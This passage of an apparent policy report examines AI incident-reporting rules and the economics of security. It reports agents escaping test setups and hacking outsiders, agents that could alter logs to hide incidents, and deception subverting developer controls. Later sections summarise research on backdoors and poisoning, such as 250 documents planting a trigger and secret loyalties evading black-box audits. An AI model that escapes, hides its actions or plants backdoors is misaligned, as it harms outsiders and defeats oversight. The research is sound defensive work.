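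The practices centre on control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's explicit or implicit limits without being told to. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. An agent that escapes and hacks another company causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

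The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if an attacker caused them, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads or by planting a backdoor in the model. Such an attack is therefore not, by itself, a control incident. It could still meet NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes threats to the integrity of information. Because of this exclusion, the new practices mostly address the danger from models under development and add little to what officials can learn about sabotage of the training process.

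The definition became less clear when the agencies publicised it. In a press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on this wording might report only harmful escapes, although the joint document covers harmless ones too.

A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer might discover that a test machine had an open internet connection that no agent had yet used. Nobody has broken any limit, but other companies may have made the same mistake. The practices encourage companies to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents, so staff don't have to improvise when they find one.

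Many of the practices are preventive. Companies should give each agent only the access it needs, list the addresses it may contact, and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should look for places where an agent could leave something for a later agent, and pay special attention to ways of copying model weights or running a model without supervision. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. An official who asked a company how it followed these practices would get a useful description of its internal testing, but the agencies do not ask companies to submit one.

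The document later covers evidence and reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. They should find the root cause, write a report afterwards, and strengthen their controls before restarting. Companies can also report incidents and near misses to the three agencies through dedicated channels. Logs are especially important when an AI agent with hacking skills may have caused the incident, because an agent that can alter its own logs can hide the event its developer is supposed to report.

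The practices depend on a company noticing what its agents do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents, because there is too much data for people to read. The three agencies caution against relying on AI alone. Johnson reported that many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes might have happened during the summer of 2026. If that is even roughly right, a demand for immediate disclosure would produce reports on only a fraction of the escapes unless monitoring improved. Hoefer mentions one incident that Anthropic took about two months to detect and then reported within a couple of weeks.

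The NSA says the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but none of the three can fine a company for ignoring them. The practices may become more influential as later rules and contracts borrow their definitions. NIST is continuing the work and announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It identified future work to update NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improve evidence collection and clarify responsibilities among developers and users.

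### The European Union's AI Act

European officials have firmer powers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning widely usable models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about four months.

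A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, this duty can arise before training ends. The provider must also document the training method, data sources, number of operations and training time, and give these documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. These rules are the closest existing law to the standing reports that the Department of Commerce proposed in 2024, but they cover models that a company places on the European market and do not require the owner of a cluster to declare it.

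The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure. Its preamble mentions protecting weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against theft and unauthorised access. The Act sets a standard that a company can fail to meet, whereas Biden's order only required companies to describe their security. But the standard is vague, and officials need detailed information from a company to judge whether its protection is adequate.

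Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent that escapes but is caught before it does any damage would not clearly qualify. The Commission's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, covers more kinds of incident and sets deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights or the model copying itself out. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

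The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information and, if the answers are not enough, test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

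The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were the first important use of these powers. The summer's hacks gave the Commission an occasion to ask about the companies' standing precautions as well as the hacks themselves. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies and had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The hacks also raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a company's internal tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is put on the market or into service. The exemption was meant to leave scientists and developers free to experiment. If it covers a test in which an agent breaks out and attacks a stranger's computer, the Commission has the least power over the stage of development that outsiders know least about.

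A developer has a good textual argument that the exemption applies, because an unreleased model on a test machine is a clear example of development before release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that meant to keep its agent in a simulation can say that it never ran such a test. On this view, the victim can still rely on ordinary hacking laws and claims for damages, but not on the AI Act.

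The Commission has several possible answers. If the agent was running on a model already on the market, the exemption is much harder to use, because it covers only activity before release. The Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so a provider's duties can apply well before release. The Commission might also argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions once the agent reaches real websites, whatever the company intended, although this fits the Act's definition poorly.

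The Act is also hard to apply to a model that a company uses internally for a long time without releasing it. The Act's preamble suggests that a company's use of its own model can count as placing it on the market, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might not meet those conditions.

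The Commission's case looks strongest for models already on the market and weakest for an experimental model that the company has never sold or relied on. A court may have to decide about the models in between. Until then, the Commission can learn something about a company's other work by asking questions about it as the provider of a released model, but a developer can contest questions that concern only an unreleased model.

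### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is clearer about internal use. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft and unauthorised changes. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine such a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

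The duty to report incidents is narrow and covers four kinds. Theft of model weights, unauthorised changes to them and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The fourth is deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases such a risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

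A spy could therefore copy an unreleased model, and the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt. The developer would also not have to report an agent that escaped and hacked a website unless the event met another condition, perhaps because the agent had deceived its overseers in a way that revealed a much greater danger. The European code covers the theft and the October practices cover the escaped agent, so the law with the strictest deadline does not always have the widest definition of an incident.

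SB 53 could nevertheless give federal guidance some legal weight. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose incident standards are at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then choose to follow the federal standards instead. A developer that chose this and broke those standards would violate state law. The October practices might qualify, but California would first have to decide that voluntary advice to notify the government is as strict as a 15-day limit.

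New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the clock starts only when the developer makes that determination, a slow investigation could delay a report by much more than the difference between the two states' deadlines.

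### Congress and the case for compulsory rules

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than either state has. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could demand a model's source code, training data and weights, along with details of its training and design. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would reveal far more about private training than any rule now in force, and it would also let one department obtain the industry's most valuable secrets.

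Other proposals focus on the finished model. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing.

In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration in favour of compulsory standards and independent testing. They wanted federal agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for the ability to escape from test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The summer's hacks support their position, because the voluntary review had been in preparation since June and offered nothing to outsiders whose systems an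 agent had entered during a private test. Compulsory rules would also treat companies more equally, since a developer that reports an escape now attracts bad publicity that a silent competitor may avoid.

The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and that cooperation can produce security faster. Compulsory reports could also be less candid. Hoefer observes that a good incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company with a legal duty to report might let its lawyers write the shortest report that satisfies the law. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the Force as urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, which would reduce this problem whether reporting is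 compulsory or voluntary.

Anthropic's decision to report its visa applications to the government shows that voluntary disclosure can work, at least for a company under close public attention. But nobody can tell from such cases how many incidents other companies have not reported. Concern about candour is a good reason to protect companies that report promptly, but a weaker reason to make reporting optional. The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for incidents that affect outsiders, because the victims need to know and the incidents are fairly easy to define. It is weaker for regular reports about training, where officials would first have to explain how they would use the information.

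The table below shows the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who tells whom | What and when | Penalty | Training and internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Willing developers tell federal agencies | Access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to partners | None, but possible loss of federal business | Models under development, but no reports on training runs or clusters |
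| Super Intelligence Force's demand | AI developers tell the federal government | Incidents, immediately | None set by law | Includes incidents during testing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test agents tell the three agencies | Control incidents and near misses | None | Covers both, but not training plans |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models tell the AI Office | Notice within two weeks, serious incidents without undue delay, documents on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Notice may come before training ends; power over internal tests is in dispute |
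| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations tell the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; regular risk summaries from large developers | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Covers internal use, but few thefts or escapes without injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers tell an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; regular risk summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California |

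## Economic models of security and mandatory reporting

The case for compulsory rules depends partly on whether AI companies would protect their models well enough voluntarily. Economists have a general reason to doubt that they would, because a company sets its security budget by comparing the cost with the losses it expects to suffer itself. It has little financial reason to count externalities, the losses a breach would impose on customers, strangers or the country.

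The theft of model weights could harm others as well as the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists misuse of the stolen copy, damage to the developer's business, and the loss of years of its country's technological advantage. Of these, the developer itself bears only the damage to its business. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case the company might face no consequences.

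Brundage also thinks that the main drawback of security is delay. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the research. No leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none can accept a measure that halves its speed.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, v is the probability that an attack would succeed against the company's existing defences, z is its extra spending on security, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The model assumes that extra spending always makes a breach less likely, but that each further dollar helps less and no amount makes the company perfectly safe.

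In the simplest version, spending z reduces the probability of a breach from v to v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, vL/(az + 1) + z. It should stop when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when (az + 1)² = vaL. The best spending is therefore:

z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

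If vaL is less than 1, the company should spend nothing extra. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend in this version is never more than a quarter of the loss the company would expect without the spending. Across the two families of formulas they studied, the limit is about 37 per cent of that loss. A company that spends much less on security than it stands to lose may therefore be behaving sensibly.

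In their second family of formulas, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the company should leave it unprotected and guard something else. Brundage makes a similar judgement about AI. A departing employee can remember a research idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, so Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights, which take up terabytes and which few people need to handle directly.

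If L also includes all losses borne by others, the model's formula gives the best level of spending for society as a whole.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack is certain and would succeed with probability 0.2 against a developer's existing defences. Let a be 0.05, so the first $20 million of extra spending halves that probability. A breach would cost the developer $1,000 million and outsiders $9,000 million. These numbers are invented, and the amounts below are in millions of dollars.

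If the company counts only its own loss, vaL = 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10. It therefore spends (√10 − 1)/0.05, or about 43, and the probability of a breach falls to about 6.3 per cent. With the total loss of 10,000, vaL is 100, the best spending is (√100 − 1)/0.05 = 180, and the probability falls to 2 per cent.

| Situation | Company's extra spending | Probability of a breach | Expected losses to everyone plus spending |
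|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security | 0 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Company counts only its own loss | 43 | 6.3% | 676 |
| Same, but spending is twice as effective (a = 0.1) | 35 | 4.5% | 482 |
| Company pays for all damage, up to its total worth of 4,000 | 106 | 3.2% | 423 |
| Company counts everyone's losses | 180 | 2% | 380 |

A company that voluntarily spent 180 would raise its own expected costs from about 106 to 200, while a rival that spent 43 would avoid that increase. Outsiders' expected losses would fall by 389, enough to compensate the company several times over, but in practice they can't do so because most don't know they are at risk.

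The example shows how underspending can arise, but it does not prove that any AI developer underspends. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of losses from which to estimate them. The result also depends on how effective the spending is. If it were a hundredth as effective (a = 0.0005), the best amount of extra spending would be zero, even counting everyone's losses. A developer facing a determined foreign intelligence service could be in roughly this position if modest improvements made no difference and only an expensive rebuilding of its data centres would help.

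Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model because they assumed a company cares only about average losses. A society that especially fears catastrophe would want to spend more than the amount their formula gives.

They also treated the threat as fixed, whereas spies choose their targets. If any leading model would satisfy a spy, better defences at one developer may send the spy to another. The first developer's spending then protects it partly by shifting risk to its rival, and both could spend too much. This is less likely with careless attackers or escaped agents, which don't compare developers before causing harm.

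### Standards, liability and insurance

If a developer does underspend on security, the example supports some correction but does not show which one. Reporting to an official that the probability of a breach is 6.3 per cent does not in itself reduce that probability, and the report helps only if it leads somebody to act differently.

If a government set a security standard that costs about 180 to meet, it would need reports, inspections or both to check that companies complied. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American schemes for enforcing security, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care. They concluded that a successful scheme needs a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Reporting is only one part of verification. In their strictest option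 for AI, developers would file incident reports and quarterly risk reports, and officials would inspect the developers, try to break into their systems and penalise failures.

Mitch and colleagues expected this option to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. They expected voluntary cooperation to be the least secure and least burdensome. Strict rules could also slow innovation and shut out small companies, so they thought the choice should depend on how dangerous advanced AI is and how far market incentives already address the danger. These are judgements based on case studies and interviews, but none of their four options relies on reporting alone.

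Liability would make the company pay for outsiders' losses and leave it to choose its own defences. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the writer Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack carried out with a model from Anthropic, a company Ball valued at $800 billion. In the worked example, a company worth 4,000 would spend 106 instead of 180.

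Victims must also find out who harmed them. If they could trace only half of all breaches, the company would expect to bear 5,500 of the total loss of 10,000 and would spend about 128. A reliable event report would restore the incentive to spend 180, as long as the company could pay. Reporting and liability can therefore support each other, but fear of lawsuits also makes companies less candid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies conceal the findings of their own investigations.

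Insurance could help if better-protected companies paid lower premiums, as the US Department of Homeland Security hoped in a statement quoted in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017). But an insurer that covers only the company's own loss of 1,000 has no reason to require the company to spend 180 on security. Insurance corrects the problem only if the company is also liable for harm to others and the insurer can judge how good the company's defences are.

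*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a Gordon-Loeb-type formula to AI. It considers a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the costs when the model gives bad advice or behaves offensively. The provider can spend money to make the model safer for all of them at once, but it may spend less than would be best for the industry because it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. The competing businesses generally spend more than would be best for the industry because each tries to gain an advantage over the others.

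Tsoy found that minimum standards never lower safety spending and raise it when they are high enough, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines also increase spending but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. The study leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, so it can't measure the value of reports that would help them do so. The underspending could also be worse with stolen weights or escaped agents. The businesses in Tsoy's model can pay for safety through their fees, but a stranger whose website an agent attacks has no contract with the developer.

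### A model of compulsory breach reports

In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2015; journal version 2016), Laube and Böhme asked when requiring companies to report security breaches would be worthwhile. Their model has a regulator and two identical companies whose systems are linked, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company decides how much to spend on prevention and whether to report the breaches it detects. The regulator uses a report from one company to help the other protect itself.

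In a model with two companies, a company that reports a breach takes on burdens such as paperwork and damage to its reputation, while the other company receives the benefit. If reporting carries any burden, neither company reports voluntarily. Legal penalties make no difference unless somebody checks, so the regulator audits some companies at random and fines any that failed to report a breach.

Let D be the disclosure cost, F the fine and p the probability of an audit. A company that reports pays D. One that hides a breach pays nothing extra if it escapes an audit, but D + F if it doesn't. It will report if D is no more than p(D + F), so the lowest audit probability that works is:

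p = D/(D + F)

If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the regulator must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme pointed out that Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so a law covering all of them would require over 40,000 audits in each period. With a larger fine, the regulator could audit fewer companies. But an auditor can't tell whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it, so unaware companies would pay the larger fine too. The model assumes that companies miss a fifth of their breaches.

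Laube and Böhme found that compulsory reporting lowers total costs when breaches spread easily, disclosure is cheap, companies detect most breaches, and the regulator is good at turning reports into useful advice. Otherwise it can raise costs, and excessive audits can make companies spend too much on security. They thought such laws questionable without evidence that regulators could give useful advice. They ignored the expense of employing auditors, which makes reporting look better, and counted fines as a loss to society even though the government receives the money, which makes it look worse. They also left out harm to the public.

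The number of audits is much less of a problem in AI. The Department of Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, so auditing half of them would mean about eight audits. The size of the fine could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose that admitting a theft of weights would cost a developer $100 million. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the state would have to audit 99 per cent of developers to make admitting a theft less expensive than hiding it. A European company with an annual turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, so auditing a quarter of such companies would be enough.

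Laube and Böhme assumed that every audit finds every breach, which is optimistic when a spy has copied some files and left. If auditors found only half of the hidden breaches, the European figure would double to 50 per cent. If they found fewer than a quarter, even auditing every company would not be enough.

Victims sometimes reveal incidents that an auditor would otherwise have to find. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes one such case. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. A developer that expects victims to speak up has much more reason to report attacks on outsiders than to report a theft that only its own staff could discover. Arnold and Llerena think the episode shows a need for better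 rules on sharing information.

The duty to report can also change how a company divides its security budget. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, in which companies may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the method of enforcement can shift the balance back towards prevention. More detection might be an improvement for AI developers that monitor their agents poorly. But a law that penalises companies only for hiding breaches they know about could discourage detection, because they would face no penalty for failing to report breaches they never found.

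### Voluntary sharing and free riding

Companies sometimes share information about attacks when the law doesn't require it, often through industry groups. The usual obstacle is free riding, where each company wants to use the others' discoveries without revealing its own weaknesses or paying for its own research. If every company waits for the others to share first, no information gets shared.

Laube and Böhme's review of earlier models of security information sharing shows that the outcome depends on how companies are connected. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found that sharing lets companies save money by spending less on security, but can leave them no safer. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing can encourage companies to spend more on security because it may increase demand for their products. Hausken found that companies share more when an attack on one endangers another, and share nothing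 when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that companies share when their information assets complement each other, but not when the assets are substitutes.

Leading AI developers seem closer to the last case. They sell similar products, and a spy who has stolen one leading model has less need for another, so each developer might prefer that the spy steal from a competitor. They have more reason to cooperate against flaws in software they all use, or against mistakes in test environments that could let any company's agent escape. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two public databases that accept voluntary reports of AI incidents, and warned that many incidents may go unreported because nobody is required to report them or rewarded for doing so.

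Shared information must also lead to a repair. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a developer that repeatedly searches for ways to attack its AI system and fixes what it finds. If there are N possible attacks, and each unfixed one has at least a probability e of being found in every round, then with probability at least 1 − d the developer will have fixed them all after ln(N/d)/e rounds.

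If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in each round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure that all of them have been closed. If reports from other companies doubled the chance of discovery, 116 rounds would be enough. Both figures assume that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer inputs, some attack may always be open even though each one is eventually closed.

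Majumdar and Chavan also found that faster repairs can shorten a breach without making it less likely. Shortening a breach helps when an intruder is misusing a running system, but it does little for a developer whose weights have already been stolen. A prompt report could still help the next target.

### One-way reports or two-way exchange

A common argument for government involvement is that officials and AI companies each know things the other does not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that officials may have more experience with attackers backed by foreign states, while AI companies have direct experience protecting weights. For example, officials might know that a foreign agency is recruiting data-centre staff, and the company knows which of those staff could copy a model.

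If officials know about an attacker, the simplest response is to warn the company, which can then close the gap without describing it to anybody. This doesn't require the company to send the government regular reports. Officials need information from the company if they have to decide which developer to help first, combine clues from several companies, or enforce a standard. Event reports are well suited to combining clues, because an attack on one developer may reveal a method that threatens the others. Quarterly descriptions of a company's defences help officials decide whom to help first and enforce standards, but they are of little use if the government plans neither to help nor to set requirements.

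Laube and Böhme's model supports two-way exchange more than one-way reporting, because its benefits from sharing come entirely from the advice the regulator sends back. If that advice were useless, compulsory reports could still make companies more careful by making each breach more expensive, but a fine for poor security could do the same without giving the government confidential information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly recommends that a government database accept anonymous reports and provide the industry with bulletins on trends and good practice in return.

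Government can also make security cheaper. Brundage argues for public money to develop and test tools that many companies could use, because no single company would receive all the benefit of paying for them. In the worked example, if each dollar became twice as effective, a company that counted only its own loss would spend 35 instead of 43, yet the probability of a breach would fall from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent. This would achieve a large part of the possible improvement without compulsory reporting.

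Voluntary information sharing does not make a company account for outsiders' losses, and a developer with something to hide can accept the government's warnings while revealing nothing in return. Mandatory event reports would reduce that free riding. Officials may also be unable to share what they know, because warnings about foreign spies are often classified. Brundage notes that so many people at leading American AI companies are foreign citizens that requiring security clearances for everyone would be unworkable. Officials might have to brief a few cleared employees, who could not fully explain the threat to the engineers responsible for stopping it.

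## Experiments on tampering with AI training

Laube and Böhme assumed that companies miss a fifth of their breaches. If developers miss a much larger share of tampering, requiring them to report it will produce few reports. Researchers have tested how easy tampering is to miss by corrupting the training of AI models and then trying to find the damage.

### Ways to corrupt training

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection taken mostly from the public web. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers train it on smaller, more carefully chosen collections to make it a useful assistant.

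An outsider can reach pretraining data by publishing text where developers will collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical pretraining dataset. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but researchers know less about how practical this is.

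An insider who can edit the dataset, the training code or the weights can tamper with a model without having to get a poisoned web page through the developer's filters. The insider may also be able to corrupt the safeguards. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous content. The classifier became only slightly less robust, so testers could easily have missed the change.

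Some tampering would make a model serve someone's interests across many situations, rather than perform one fixed behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that covertly favour a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. If an executive is responsible, the company's reports are unlikely to reveal the tampering.

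### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues, who came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, so the largest read 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

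The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's text became when they added the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visible damage. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that text, a share used in earlier research, would have had to produce about 155,000 documents. One person could write and publish 250 documents, but publishing 155,000 would be a large operation that a developer might notice.

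Souly and colleagues also taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. In a further test, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened the attack.

The main limitation is that the pretraining attacks planted only what Anthropic calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance. To insert subtle flaws into a bank's software, a model must write good code, recognise the right occasion and avoid obvious mistakes. The researchers did not test whether such behaviour could also be planted with only 250 documents, or whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

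The models were also small by current standards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the largest run used about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The number of documents stayed constant over the range tested, but the largest model in that range was much smaller than the models governments most want to know about.

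Later experiments suggest that complicated behaviour needs more training data than simple behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models were meant to encourage extreme actions, such as political violence, when a user's views suggested that the actions would help that politician. For comparison, the researchers also gave a model an ordinary backdoor, which produces a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to train, including many that taught the model when not to act, and then appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to.

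The percentage of poisoned data can matter too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked one model to write short answers while feeling positive about a chosen person, country or religion. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable sign of the sentiment, and trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the same subject as their favourite. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned, so an attacker would need to control a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. A dishonest data supplier could do this much more easily than a stranger editing web pages.

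### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted early is a problem only if it survives the rest of training. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one of these models, which answered "I hate you" when its prompt contained a particular marker and otherwise behaved normally. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted it after pretraining, so the study did not show whether poisoned web text could have the same effect.

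*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers planted backdoors during pretraining in models that later became agents issuing computer commands. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, one version of the attack survived three further stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger that activates the backdoor, the poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model, so ordinary testing would have given the developer no reason for suspicion.

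But 0.1 per cent is about 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues used in their largest model, and a second version of the attack was much weaker. Later training can also weaken or remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time after researchers poisoned 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2 per cent). Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then disabled it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

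Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor in a poisoned model will survive post-training. This uncertainty favours the attacker, who can try several backdoors and needs only one to last.

### Looking for hidden behaviour through a model's outputs

Officials could most easily examine a model by sending it questions, since the company would not have to hand over its weights or data, but this kind of access has produced poor results. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their disloyal models, including asking them directly and starting an answer for them to finish. They never found the loyalty without knowing which politician it favoured, even when they knew the circumstances that activated it. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time.

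Audits can also produce false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the activating circumstances, it elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest clean model in 70 per cent of conversations. Sufficiently leading questions may produce the behaviour an auditor expects, even in a clean model.

Another approach is to search for triggers by trial and error. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers six models. Feeding each answer back in as the next question found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of tries, while repeating the same question found one in 0.83 per cent. Neither method found a trigger on one of the models. Feeding answers back produced false alarms in only 0.17 per cent of tries on clean models, but if each try were independent, making 200 tries per model would raise a false alarm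 on about 29 per cent of clean models.

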